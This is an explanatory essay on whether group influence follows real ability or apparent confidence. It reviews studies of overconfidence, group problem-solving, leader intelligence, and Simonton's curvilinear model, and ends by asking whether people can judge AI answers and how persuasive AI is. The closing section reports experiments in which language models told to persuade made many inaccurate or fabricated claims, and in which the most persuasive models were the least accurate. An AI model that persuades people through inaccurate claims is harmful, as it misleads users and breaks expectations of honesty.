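Earlier research is mixed on whether such impressions last. Anderson and Brion cite a 1998 study by Delroy Paulhus in which narcissists impressed their group at first but lost that advantage over time. They suggest that narcissists become unpopular because they are domineering, not because they overrate their abilities. In a later study, Paulhus and Peter Harms found that people who were overconfident about their intellectual skills seemed more intelligent even to close acquaintances.

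### What this adds about cause and effect

Overconfidence correlated more strongly with rated competence than with status, both in the pairs (.42 against .21) and in the student teams (.29 against .19). Correlations usually weaken with each step along a causal chain, so the opposite should hold if overconfident people took charge first and seemed competent as a result. The pattern fits a chain in which confidence makes people seem competent and seeming competent then gives them status, although both samples are too small to be sure.

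If confidence raises status only in this way, dividing the two correlations from the first study gives a rough estimate of how much rated competence affects status:

.21 / .42 = .50

This figure, unlike the .60 in the meta-analysis, does not use the correlation between ratings of competence and ratings of status, which same-rater bias inflates most directly. If the effect of reputation (*a*) is .50, the previous section's equation, .19 = .30*a* + *c*, leaves only .04 for any effect of ability that bypasses reputation (*c*). The .50 estimate is probably too high, because confident people may also gain influence directly, by talking more or refusing to back down. Status in a pair of students is also not quite the same as leadership of a group.

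After 15 weeks, members of the student teams largely agreed about who had led the team, but not about who was competent. Differences between the people being rated accounted for 51% of the variation in status ratings but only 12% of the variation in competence ratings. This fits less well with the idea that a shared reputation for ability produced the leaders, since that should have meant more agreement about ability. But members may simply have been able to see who made the decisions and coordinated the work, while each had a different idea of what counted as skill.

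Anderson and Brion also checked whether overconfidence helped men more than women, or worked only for people with some real ability. They found no sign of either, but with samples of around 100 students they could easily have missed a moderate difference. All three studies used undergraduates at a West Coast university, and nobody's job depended on choosing the right person to follow.

### Why groups listen to confident people

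Groups have some reason to listen to confident people, because people judge their own intelligence somewhat better than chance. A group with no other information does better by following the more confident of two members than by choosing between them at random. But the group can't tell from a person's manner whether the confidence is deserved, so overconfident people gain some of the same influence.

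Unlike people who deliberately try to look intelligent, most of the overconfident students probably believed their self-estimates, which they gave in private with nobody to impress. Someone who sincerely believes they know the answer doesn't have to pretend, so the group can't catch them lying. In the photograph task, partners also couldn't find out who was right, because the researchers never told them the correct ratings. Jessica Kennedy and colleagues later tested what happens when a group does find out.

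## What happens when real ability can be checked?

In *When overconfidence is revealed to others*, Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) ran experiments in which people learned how well others had actually done. In the first, 140 people worked in groups of four. Halfway through the session, each group heard its members' individual rankings on the task read aloud. The researchers compared each member's status in the group before and after the announcement.

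| | Before the group heard the rankings | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of actual performance with status | .44 | .58 |
| Chance that the better performer of two has the higher status | 65% | 70% |
| Regression weight of actual performance | .20 | .51 |
| Regression weight of confidence | .33 | .27 (no longer significant) |

Actual performance predicted status before anyone heard the rankings, and predicted it better afterward. With 140 people, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from .30 to .56 before the rankings were heard and from .46 to .68 after. But both correlations come from the same people, so the comparison between them is more precise than those ranges suggest.

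The groups began to reward ability more, but they did not clearly reward confidence much less. The weight of actual performance more than doubled, while the weight of confidence fell only from .33 to .27. The weight of confidence was no longer statistically significant, but a small drop can be enough to cause that, so it doesn't show that confidence stopped mattering.

Once their real ability was revealed, overconfident members fell no lower in status than equally able members who had been modest. In two further studies, Kennedy and colleagues also found that people still viewed someone positively after learning that the person had been overconfident.

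If this is generally true, overconfidence carries little risk. Suppose an assured manner adds one point of status until the truth comes out, and nothing after that. Someone who overstates their ability then never does worse than someone modest, however likely exposure is. If exposure instead left them one point below the modest person, overstatement would raise their status on average only when the chance of exposure was below one half. Employers and voters may be less forgiving than the members of a laboratory group, who had little to lose by listening to the wrong person.

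### Skill at the task and general intelligence

Even the .44 correlation from before the announcement is more than twice the .19 for intelligence tests. This may be partly because members had already worked together for half a session and seen who was doing well. Also, someone who was tired or bored that day would have performed badly and contributed little, which would raise the correlation.

But the main reason is probably that the two figures concern different abilities. A group wants a leader who is good at its current task, which takes knowledge and practice as well as general reasoning.

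Suppose test scores affect status only by making people better at the task. The correlation between test scores and status would then be .44 multiplied by the correlation between test scores and task performance. To arrive at .19, test scores would have to correlate with performance at

.19 / .44 ≈ .43

That value is believable for a puzzle, but higher than the estimates of .22 and .31 for job performance. With those estimates, the same calculation gives only .10 to .14. The .19 is therefore weak evidence that groups ignore ability, because a group can respond quite strongly to the ability it needs and still produce a low correlation between intelligence test scores and leadership.

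### When the right answer wins

Group members can check the answers to some problems themselves, so nobody has to tell them who is right. Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis (1986) called these problems intellective, meaning that they have a correct answer that someone can demonstrate within a shared system such as arithmetic or logic. Judgmental problems, such as which of two good candidates to hire, are at the other extreme and have no answer that can be proved.

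Demonstrability is how close a problem comes to the intellective extreme, where an answer can be shown to be correct. Laughlin and Ellis say it depends on the people as well as the problem. For an answer to be demonstrable, the group must agree on the system for solving the problem and have enough information to reach the answer. Members who are wrong must know enough to recognize the right answer, and the member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it to them.

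*Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) used a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check. Paul looks at Linda, who looks at Patrick. Paul is married, Patrick is unmarried, and Linda could be either. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, though most people think it is impossible to tell. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

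Swiss students tried the puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. Only 22% solved it alone, but 63% had the right answer after the discussion. In 11 of the 22 groups, at least one member had solved it beforehand, and all 11 groups adopted that answer. In five of them, a single member persuaded others who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four of the 11, the most confident member had been wrong. (The researchers left out another group that had a solver but gave a different answer, because its members argued that widowers may count as neither married nor unmarried.)

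Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins", and it makes a great difference to how well groups do. If 22% of people can solve a puzzle, the probability that a random group of four contains at least one solver is

1 − .78⁴ ≈ .63

If one member with the right answer is enough, 63% of groups will succeed, but only about 4% will if a group adopts the right answer only when three of its four members already have it. Groups working on judgmental problems behave more in the second way, usually adopting a view that about two thirds of the members share. The exact match between the 63% figure and the Swiss result is partly luck, since only half of the Swiss groups had a member who solved the problem alone and three others worked out the answer together.

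The solvers could still have persuaded others by sounding confident. To rule this out, Trouche and colleagues had people read a single argument online, without seeing or hearing anyone make it. Of 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 39% switched to the right one. None of the 19 who had been right switched after reading an argument for the wrong answer. The most confident people were about as likely to change their minds as the least confident. In another version, the researchers altered the puzzle so that the argument that had worked was no longer valid. Only one person in 26 accepted it, so people seem to have followed the logic rather than the wording.

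Other experiments are less encouraging. Trouche and colleagues describe one by Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek (1997), in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. When the more confident partner was right, all 24 pairs adopted that partner's answer. When the more confident partner was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs still did. In a similar experiment, Nicholas Aramovich and James Larson (2013) found that confidence influenced the discussion more than correctness did. Members who were the only ones with the right answer tended not to speak up if they doubted it.

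These results conflict less than they seem to. In a multiple-choice test, some people guess the right answer and can't explain it. Trouche and colleagues counted a solution to the puzzle as correct only if the student could also justify it. So groups fairly reliably adopt the right answer when a member understands it and states it, but a checkable problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will do both. The groups in Anderson and Kilduff's study also had checkable problems, yet they nearly always went with the first answer anyone offered.

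Confidence can have more influence on judgmental problems. Trouche and colleagues cite research by Asher Koriat (2012) on perception and general knowledge, in which weighting each member's answer by that member's confidence reproduced the outcome of group discussion. If one member remembers that a city has two million inhabitants and another remembers three million, neither can prove it, so the others can judge only by how sure each of them sounds.

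Even on a single task, it can be easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) asked groups of four, and four people working separately, to work out a hidden rule from examples. The groups were only as good as the second-best of the four individuals at recognizing correct rules, but as good as the best individual at rejecting rules that didn't fit the evidence. One counterexample refutes a rule, whereas the correct rule may be one of several that fit all the examples so far. Groups may therefore reject a member's wrong answer more reliably than they follow a member who is right.

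A person who wins an argument also does not necessarily become leader, because lasting authority depends on others expecting that person to be right again. Once the others understand why the answer to Linda's puzzle is yes, they no longer need the person who explained it. In the Swiss classes, 39% of students later solved two new versions of the puzzle alone, up from the 22% who had solved the first one. An able person who can demonstrate an answer can settle that question, but may gain little authority over the next one.

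### How groups find their expert

The review *Status cues and expertise assessment in groups* describes growing evidence that groups perform better when members correctly identify their experts and defer to them. But Littlepage and Mueller's 1997 work, the starting point for *Separating the confident from the correct* (2013), indicates that groups often struggle to distinguish experts from people who stand out for other reasons.

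*Expertise in Group Problem-Solving*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of Illinois, lists what a group needs to recognize its expert. The task must be demonstrable, consistent (presumably so that people who do well once will do well again), and difficult, since nobody stands out on a problem that everyone can solve. The group's members need equal status, useful information about one another, and experience with the task and with each other.

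The dissertation used a code-breaking game that meets the requirements for the task well. Ten letters stand for ten numbers. Players propose a sum in letters, learn the answer in letters, then guess what a letter stands for and immediately find out whether they are right. This feedback means that players soon drop bad ideas, whoever proposed them. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), groups of three, four or five needed fewer rounds to crack the code than the best of the same number of people working alone. This shows that groups can use what their members know when they get feedback, but it doesn't show that the best player became leader.

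Repeated contact helps because one result is a poor guide to anyone's skill. Suppose people's results on any two problems of the same kind correlate at only .20, because luck plays a large part. A record of *k* results then correlates with lasting skill at

√(.20*k* / (1 + .20(*k* − 1)))

This correlation is .45 for a single result, .75 for five and .91 for twenty. By comparison, acquaintances' ratings of a person's intelligence correlate at about .3 with test scores, even after years of friendship. A group can therefore learn more about someone's skill at a task from a short series of scored results than friends learn about that person's intelligence over years. But this works only if someone keeps score and the group learns how its decisions turned out. Otherwise, even after twenty meetings, members have seen little more than how confident the person appears.

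Bunderson (2003), in *Recognizing and utilizing expertise in work groups*, proposed that groups that have been together longer and share decisions judge expertise more by task-relevant cues, such as experience, while newer groups with centralized control rely more on social categories, such as gender. A study of self-managed production teams generally supported the theory. Teams also performed better when they judged expertise by education and experience instead of race and gender, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Work groups perform best when expertise is judged from task-relevant cues*. The causation could partly run the other way, because a team that is doing well may find it easier to see who is responsible for its success.

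None of this helps if members don't much care whether the answer is right. Nate Meikle, who studies demonstrability in workplace teams, points out that an employee may want to please the boss more than to solve the problem. *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (Niccum, 2022), a university news report on Meikle's research, uses the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold could stop the rubber seals in the booster rockets from working. They were right but could not demonstrate it, and they failed to persuade the managers, who had reasons to want the launch to go ahead. At a hearing after the disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman put a piece of the rubber in ice water and showed everyone in the room that it no longer sprang back.

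Influence is therefore most likely to follow ability when people get prompt feedback, can check answers for themselves, work together repeatedly and lose something by being wrong. These conditions also support one another, because a stake in the result gives people a reason to check, and feedback over repeated work lets them see how often each person has been right.

### Does ability count for more over a career?

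Working life seems to meet several of these conditions better than a laboratory session does. Colleagues know one another for years, results are recorded, and a firm can lose money by promoting the wrong person. If these conditions made influence depend much more on ability, the correlation between intelligence test scores in youth and leadership in middle age should be well above .19.

Sweden has unusually good data because its military tested nearly all men at about 18, before success at work could affect their scores or reputations. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, linked the results for 1.3 million men to their later careers. The median chief executive of a large firm had scored above 83% of men in cognitive ability and above 92% in psychologists' interview ratings of traits such as initiative and emotional stability. Fewer than a fifth of these chief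 executives were in the top 5% for cognitive ability. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, found that mayors had scored 0.68 standard deviations above the male average and members of parliament about 0.84. Elected politicians also outscored their siblings, so family background can't be the whole explanation.

*Childhood General Cognitive Ability Predicts Leadership Role Occupancy* (Daly, Egan and O'Reilly, 2015) followed 17,000 working people in two British cohorts. The participants took cognitive tests at age 10 or 11 and later reported whether they supervised anyone at work, according to Business Insider's *Kids with this characteristic are more likely to become future leaders*. In one cohort, 37.3% of children who scored one standard deviation above average later held leadership positions, against 25.4% of those one standard deviation below. In the other,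 the figures were 27.8% and 15.1%. Education explained part of the link between test scores and leadership.

These differences are about what a correlation of .2 would produce, though they look larger. If leadership follows a bell curve and the people in leadership positions are at its top end, the British percentages correspond to correlations of about .17 and .22.

A similar calculation works for the chief executives. By Adams and colleagues' figures, only about 150 of the 1.3 million men ran large firms. If all the men were ranked by how far they had risen as leaders, a typical large-firm chief executive would be about 3.9 standard deviations above average. The median one was about .95 of a standard deviation above average in cognitive ability, which implies a correlation of roughly .25 (.95 / 3.9). This matches Judge and colleagues' estimate for tests after correction for range restriction,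 which is the right comparison for a whole male population. The calculation is rough, since careers don't form a single ladder and many able men never wanted to run a company.

The same reasoning explains why politicians' scores rise with rank. Even a modest correlation produces higher average scores at higher ranks, so the rise from mayors to members of parliament is not evidence that higher offices test ability more strictly.

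Decades of records, then, don't seem to make general intelligence a much better predictor of leadership. One reason may be that employers promote people for their results at work, which depend on much besides reasoning. Adams and colleagues combined cognitive ability, the interview score and height into one score, weighting each by how well it predicted who became a chief executive. For every man running a large firm, more than 100 men in management had a higher combined score than the median large-firm chief executive. Senior managers' results are also hard to check, because a firm's profits depend on its market and on the work of thousands of other people, and nobody can see how the firm would have done under someone else.

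## Do more intelligent leaders perform better, and do followers notice?

Researchers test whether intelligence helps people lead well by checking whether groups with more intelligent leaders do better. In Judge and colleagues' meta-analysis, leaders' intelligence test scores correlated at .33 with objective measures of their groups' performance, but at only .17 with other people's opinions of how effective the leaders were. Both figures are corrected for unreliable measurement and range restriction. Of two random leaders, the more intelligent would have the better-performing group about 61% of the time and the better reputation for effectiveness about 55% of the time.

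With the same corrections, test scores correlate at .25 with becoming leader. Taken at face value, the correlations mean that intelligence helps people perform well as leaders somewhat more than it helps them become leaders, and that those who judge a leader notice only part of the benefit.

Judge and colleagues concluded instead that intelligence correlated equally well with objective measures of leadership and with people's impressions. The gap shrinks if emergence counts as an impression, which is reasonable because it also depends on opinion. Averaging the 65 test correlations for emergence with the 64 for perceived effectiveness gives about .21. Adding the nine correlations that used ratings of intelligence raises the average to .24, only .09 below the figure for objective performance.

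The .33 also comes from 14 correlations, so its precision depends on how much the true correlation varies between settings. If the standard deviation of that variation is .12, as it was for test scores and emergence, the gap between .33 and .17 is roughly four times its standard error. If it is .28, as it was for rated intelligence, the gap is a little under twice its standard error, and chance could explain it. The studies that measured results may have used different kinds of leaders and tasks from those that collected opinions, so a study that measured both for the same leaders would be a better test.

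### When intelligence helps a leader

The psychologist Fred Fiedler developed cognitive resource theory in the 1980s to explain why intelligence helps some leaders and not others. According to the theory, a leader's intelligence improves a group's results only if the leader thinks of a better plan and gets the group to carry it out. Stress interferes with planning, because leaders who are worried about failing have less attention left for it and tend to fall back on experience. The group, in turn, won't carry out the plan if the leader doesn't tell people what to do. Intelligence should therefore predict performance when stress is low and the leader is directive, meaning the leader gives clear instructions.

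Judge and colleagues tested both predictions by comparing studies, and both held up.

| Setting | Correlation between leader's intelligence and leadership | Chance that the more intelligent of two leaders does better |
|---|---|---|
| Low stress | .33 | 61% |
| High stress | −.04 | 49% |
| Directive leader | .27 | 59% |
| Nondirective leader | −.09 | 47% |

The two negative correlations are too close to zero to suggest that intelligence does harm. If the theory is right, though, a leader's intelligence is least useful in a crisis, when a group may most need good decisions.

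This is weaker support than an experiment would give, because studies of stressful jobs may differ from other studies in many other ways, such as how experienced the leaders are or how much of the work involves reasoning. The table also shows stress and directiveness separately, but the theory implies that a clever leader needs both a clear head and a willingness to give orders.

### Managers chosen by lottery

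Groups with intelligent leaders may do better for reasons other than how they are led. Firms that attract able managers often attract able workers too, and in a small group the leader's own answers count toward the score. *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) dealt with both problems in an experiment with 555 people at the University of Essex.

The researchers put people into teams of one manager and two workers. Each team had to solve numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and its score was the lowest of its results on the three kinds. The manager decided who worked on what and could change this at any time. Only the manager could see the team's score, but had to ask the workers to find out which kind of problem the team was doing worst on. Managers also solved problems themselves, and many became so absorbed in their own that they lost track of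 the team.

Everyone had already taken individual tests of the same three kinds of problem, and Weidmann and colleagues used the scores to predict how well each team would do. They randomly assigned each manager to four teams in turn and estimated the manager's contribution as the average amount by which those teams beat their predictions. A manager one standard deviation better than average raised a team's score by about .22 of a standard deviation. The effect was .28 when it included the manager's own skill at the problems, about the same as the effect of an equally large improvement in the workers' skill.

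The experiment also tested whether people who want to be in charge are good at it. After hearing what the job involved, and that managers and workers would earn the same on average, everyone rated from 1 to 10 how much they wanted to be manager. A lottery then picked the managers in 19 sessions, while in the other 20 the job went to those who gave the highest ratings, almost half of whom had answered 10.

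Teams led by these volunteers scored .13 of a standard deviation lower than teams led by lottery managers. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −.27 to .02, so the volunteers may have been no worse. That interval is probably a little too narrow, because it treats each manager's four teams as independent. Even so, the volunteers are unlikely to have been much better, though an organization that relies on people to put themselves forward would hope they were.

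Extraverts, risk-takers and men were more likely to want the job. People who wanted to be in charge also overestimated how well they had done as managers. Volunteers who thought more highly of their people skills tended to do worse on a test of recognizing emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of −.37).

Extraversion correlates at .33 with becoming leader, more strongly than intelligence does. But among managers who volunteered, it correlated at −.23 with how much a manager added to the team. Among managers chosen by lottery the correlation was −.07, so being outgoing doesn't seem to make people bad managers. Perhaps extraverts volunteer whether or not they would be good at the job, while quieter people volunteer only if they have some reason for confidence.

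### Which abilities helped

Three of the tests participants took before the experiment measured more general abilities. One used abstract patterns to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Another was a game that measured economic decision-making, or how well people allocate limited resources when they have many numbers to attend to. The third was the test of reading emotions. Weidmann and colleagues later gave versions of all three to store managers at a South American grocery chain.

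| Ability | Lottery managers (90) | Volunteer managers (96) | Store managers (94) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | .22 | .29 | −.03 |
| Economic decision-making | .23 | .10 | .19 |
| Reading emotions | −.02 | .19 | −.15 |

The first two columns give correlations with what managers added to their teams. The last column gives the number of standard deviations by which a store manager's estimated effect on sales changes for each additional standard deviation of ability.

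Weidmann and colleagues concentrate on the lottery managers, because volunteering can distort the relationship between a person's abilities and their performance. In that group, fluid intelligence and economic decision-making predicted performance about equally well. Across all 186 managers in the laboratory, fluid intelligence was the better predictor (.25, against .16 for economic decision-making). Yet the researchers, who named both abilities as predictors in the abstract of an earlier version, *How Do You Find A Good Manager?* (2024), named only economic decision-making in the abstract of the published paper, *How do you identify a good manager?* (2026).

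Both laboratory correlations are imprecise. With 90 managers and an observed correlation of .22, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between .01 and .41. The researchers also examined thirteen characteristics without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes a chance finding more likely.

The practical effect was modest too. Based on the variances in the paper, a manager one standard deviation more intelligent got about .11 of a standard deviation more out of each team than its members' skills predicted. This estimate covers only how much intelligence helps with managing people, because the researchers had already removed any benefit from the manager's own problem-solving. Intelligence may help a working manager more than this.

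In the stores, managers' intelligence made no detectable difference to sales. Weidmann and colleagues estimated each manager's effect on sales by following managers as they moved between stores from February 2020 to May 2022. This is less reliable than random assignment, because headquarters decided who moved where, and only about 13% of the 225 managers they recruited had worked in more than one store. The true figure for intelligence could lie anywhere between about −.21 and .14.

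Cognitive resource theory offers one explanation, since the data cover the Covid-19 pandemic, presumably a stressful time to run a grocery store. But economic decision-making also takes concentration, and it still predicted sales. A simpler explanation is that the economic game resembled the job more closely, because store managers allocate staff and stock all day and seldom have to complete abstract patterns.

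Good managers in the laboratory kept asking which problems were holding the team back, gave people work that suited them and kept them motivated to the end. Managers one standard deviation above average wasted their workers' effort about half as often as managers in general (8% against 16%). A clever manager might quickly work out that only the lowest score matters, but still has to turn away from their own work and ask what is holding the team back.

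Employers seem to notice people who manage well. The 73 managers whose career histories were found on LinkedIn had received an average of about 0.25 promotions a year. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on managing performance in the laboratory had received 0.16 more promotions a year on average, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on fluid intelligence had received 0.13 more. The sample is small, and the promotions include moves from a low-wage to a high-wage country in a similar job, so some may reflect ambition or opportunity. The volunteers listed an average of 4.1 management skills on their profiles, compared with 2.4 for the lottery managers.

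### Why followers might prefer a less intelligent leader

Bosses decide on promotions, but followers may see a leader differently. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that people want a leader who is more able than they are, but not so able that they can't understand what the leader says. In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) explain how this leads to a precise prediction.

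The model starts by assuming that people accept influence from anyone more intelligent than themselves. If intelligence follows a bell curve, someone at the group's average can influence 50% of the members, someone one standard deviation above it 84%, and someone two standard deviations above it 98%. Above the average, influence therefore keeps rising with intelligence, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

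Simonton then added the assumption that people can follow the reasoning of someone at most one standard deviation above them in intelligence. A leader's potential followers are therefore the group members who score between the leader's level and one standard deviation below it. That range contains the most people, 38% of the group, when the leader is half a standard deviation above average.

Such a leader still has rivals, because 31% of the group is more intelligent and can find fault with the leader's ideas. Simonton therefore subtracted the share of likely critics from the share of likely followers. If *z* is the leader's distance above the group's average in standard deviations, and Φ(*z*) is the share of the group that scores below the leader, the leader's influence is

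[Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*z*)]

Here are the results for a group with an average IQ of 100, rounded to the nearest percentage point.

| Leader's IQ | Can follow the leader | Can criticize the leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16% |
| 108 | 38% | 31% | 7% |
| 115 | 34% | 16% | 18% |
| 118 | 31% | 12% | 19% |
| 130 | 14% | 2% | 11% |
| 145 | 2% | 0% | 2% |

To see why the peak is near 118, imagine making the leader slightly more intelligent. Members at the leader's own level turn from critics into followers, so each of them counts twice. Members one standard deviation below the leader stop understanding and drop out, and each of them counts once. The gains and losses balance when there are twice as many people at the lower level as at the leader's. On a bell curve, that happens at

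*z* = 1/2 + ln 2 ≈ 1.19

which is the 1.2 standard deviations in Simonton's prediction.

The peak hardly depends on the limit of one standard deviation, which looks arbitrary. If people could follow someone two standard deviations above them, the peak would move only to 1.35. It depends far more on the weight given to critics. If critics have no effect, the peak is at 0.5, and if each critic cancels out two followers, it is at 1.6. Simonton expected a lower peak in groups that care mainly about morale and relationships, and a higher one in groups that care mainly about getting a task done.

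The last step is to compare the leader's IQ with the group's average instead of the population's. In a group with an average IQ of 110, the best IQ for a leader would be about 128. Someone too intelligent to lead one group could therefore be well suited to lead a more intelligent one.

All of this assumes that intelligent leaders don't simplify what they say. Simonton reasoned that simple explanations would sound condescending to the less able members and unsophisticated to the more able ones. This is the weakest part of the model, because good teachers explain difficult ideas to beginners without offending them. If leaders could do the same, greater intelligence wouldn't make them harder to understand, and their influence would rise with intelligence and then level off without falling.

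### The test among middle managers

Antonakis and colleagues tested the model on middle managers from insurance, food, banking and other companies. Of the 379 managers, 171 took the Wonderlic, and their average score was equivalent to an IQ of about 111. About eight colleagues, mostly subordinates but also a few peers and the manager's boss, rated each manager's behavior. The researchers asked the companies for a representative set of raters so that managers couldn't pick only people who admired them.

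Ten of the rating scales described good leadership, such as inspiring people or forming a strategy. On eight of them, ratings rose with intelligence up to a point and then fell, after the researchers had allowed for personality, age, gender, company, country and year. One of these eight results met only a lenient standard of statistical significance. The peaks ranged from an IQ of 117 to 122 and averaged 120. Antonakis and colleagues had also predicted that ratings of bad leadership would be lowest at the best IQ, but they did not find this pattern.

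They had predicted a peak at 124, and the four-point difference is within sampling error. But they got 124 by adding 18 points to 106, an estimate of the subordinates' average IQ based on the test publisher's figures for office workers. Nobody tested the subordinates. The most distinctive part of Simonton's theory is that the peak moves with the group's average. A single peak for the whole sample can't test that, because an ideal IQ of 120 for every group would fit these data just as well.

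The decline beyond the peak looks steep but is uncertain. At an IQ of about 124, the average slope was −.37, with a 95% confidence interval from −.74 to almost exactly zero. At about 128, it was −.61, with an interval from −1.11 to −.11. A slope of −.61 means that ratings fall at a rate of .61 of a standard deviation for each additional standard deviation of test score (roughly 12 IQ points in this sample).

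Even these slopes may be too steep. The researchers fitted a curve whose slope changes at a constant rate, so the published slopes would put the peak at an IQ of about 117, not 120. The discrepancy seems to come from how they standardized the squared test score. A recalculation that reproduces the published peaks gives a slope of about −.4 at an IQ of 128.

Whichever slope is right, the fitted curve is symmetrical, so a manager with an IQ of 130 would get about the same ratings as one with an IQ of 110, which is close to the average for this sample. According to the curve, very intelligent managers lose the advantage that moderately intelligent ones have, but their colleagues don't see them as bad leaders. Averaged over all the scales, intelligence explained only about 4% of the variation in ratings, although nearly all of that came from the bend in the curve.

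Few of the managers were intelligent enough to provide evidence of a decline. If their scores were normally distributed, about 38 of the 171 were above the curve's peak, about 10 were above the level where its slope was −.61, and only one or two had an IQ above 140. The curve is therefore a poor guide to how people would respond to a far more intelligent person, let alone to an AI.

With so few people beyond the peak, it is also hard to tell a decline from a plateau. The researchers' method fits a symmetrical arch, which could bend downward at the top end even if ratings actually rose until about 120 and then leveled off. Analyzing the 38 managers above the peak separately would be one check, but a correlation in a group that small is uncertain by about .3 in either direction.

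The decline, if it is real, is in colleagues' ratings of the managers. Antonakis and colleagues did not measure how well the managers' teams performed, and they warn against concluding that high intelligence is unimportant for leadership. A very intelligent manager might make better decisions but explain them less clearly, so that results kept improving as ratings fell. This would fit Judge and colleagues' finding that leaders' intelligence correlates more strongly with group performance than with perceived effectiveness, though probably too few leaders are past the peak for this to explain the whole gap.

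Simonton's research on American presidents suggests a similar split. Estimates of presidents' intelligence correlate at .55 with historians' ratings of their performance, but the brightest presidents won office by the narrowest margins. The psychologist Cecil Gibb had written in 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". The presidential evidence is partly subjective, because historians' ratings are opinions too and the intelligence scores are estimates, so a president's successes could have raised both.

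## Does the influence of today's AI follow its ability or its appearance?

Researchers can compare ability and appearance in AI much as psychologists do in people. They can test a model's ability with questions that have known answers, and ask users how competent or trustworthy it seems. They can measure its influence by how often people adopt its answers, how far it moves their opinions, or how much it shapes a group's decision. Apparently nobody has calculated AI equivalents of the .19 and the .60, so the evidence comes from experiments that each cover part of the question. Most of them use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

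### Can people tell when an AI is right?

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that answers from three models were correct. The newest model was a version of GPT-4o. Participants read each question with the model's answer and explanation. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, a probability they calculated from the model's output but which users don't normally see.

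For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants gave the right one a higher probability of being correct about 59% or 60% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. That is about as often as strangers can tell from photographs which of two people is more intelligent. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so it contained information about their reliability that their explanations did not convey.

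Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. One model's long explanations had a median length of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Across all three models, participants ordered 54% of pairs correctly with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, a difference too small to suggest that length helped or hurt their judgment.

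Participants trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues counted only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at judging whether its answers were correct. But their own answers didn't improve. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they could suspect that an answer was wrong without having a better one. Specialists would probably do better at both judging the model's answers and giving their own.

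All three models are now several generations old, but the 2026 study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that newer models' confidence still exceeds their accuracy on average. The gap is largest on hard tasks, while on the easiest ones the models are underconfident. Even a model that reported its confidence honestly would therefore mislead users most often on hard questions, where they most need a warning.

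### What makes an AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on political persuasion with 19 models and 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. A typical conversation took nine minutes. Averaged across conditions, opinions moved 9.4 points more than in a control group that had no such conversation.

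The researchers varied the size of the models, how they were trained and what instructions they received.

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training, across all models | 1.6 |
| The same, among models with their developers' own fine-tuning | 0.3 (uncertain) |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (open-source models) | 2.3 |
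| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

Computing power is a rough measure of ability, since models trained with more of it usually do better on tests. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase, a developer would need about 160 times as much computing power to match the 3.5-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. What developers do to a model after its initial training can therefore matter more than its size.

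Ability may still matter substantially. Among the models that Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned identically, the largest used about 5,000 times as much computing power as the smallest. The effect in this group was 1.8 points per tenfold increase, which comes to almost 7 points across that range. The effect was significantly smaller among models fine-tuned by their developers, but the effect of size is hard to isolate in that group because developers fine-tune their models in different ways that outsiders can't observe.

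The most persuasive models were often the least accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to rely on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its claims were also about 12.5 percentage points less likely to be accurate than those of the older version. Larger models were more accurate when the fine-tuning was the same, so the loss of accuracy came from training and instructions rather than ability.

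False claims don't seem to persuade better than true ones. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasion rose with the number of claims that someone could in principle check, by about 0.3 points per claim. A model that produces many claims quickly will get more of them wrong, but the errors apparently do little to make it less persuasive.

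### Debaters against machines

A second set of experiments compared AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a conversation about something else, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. None of the 275 people tested in the first two studies had a higher estimated effect than AI's average.

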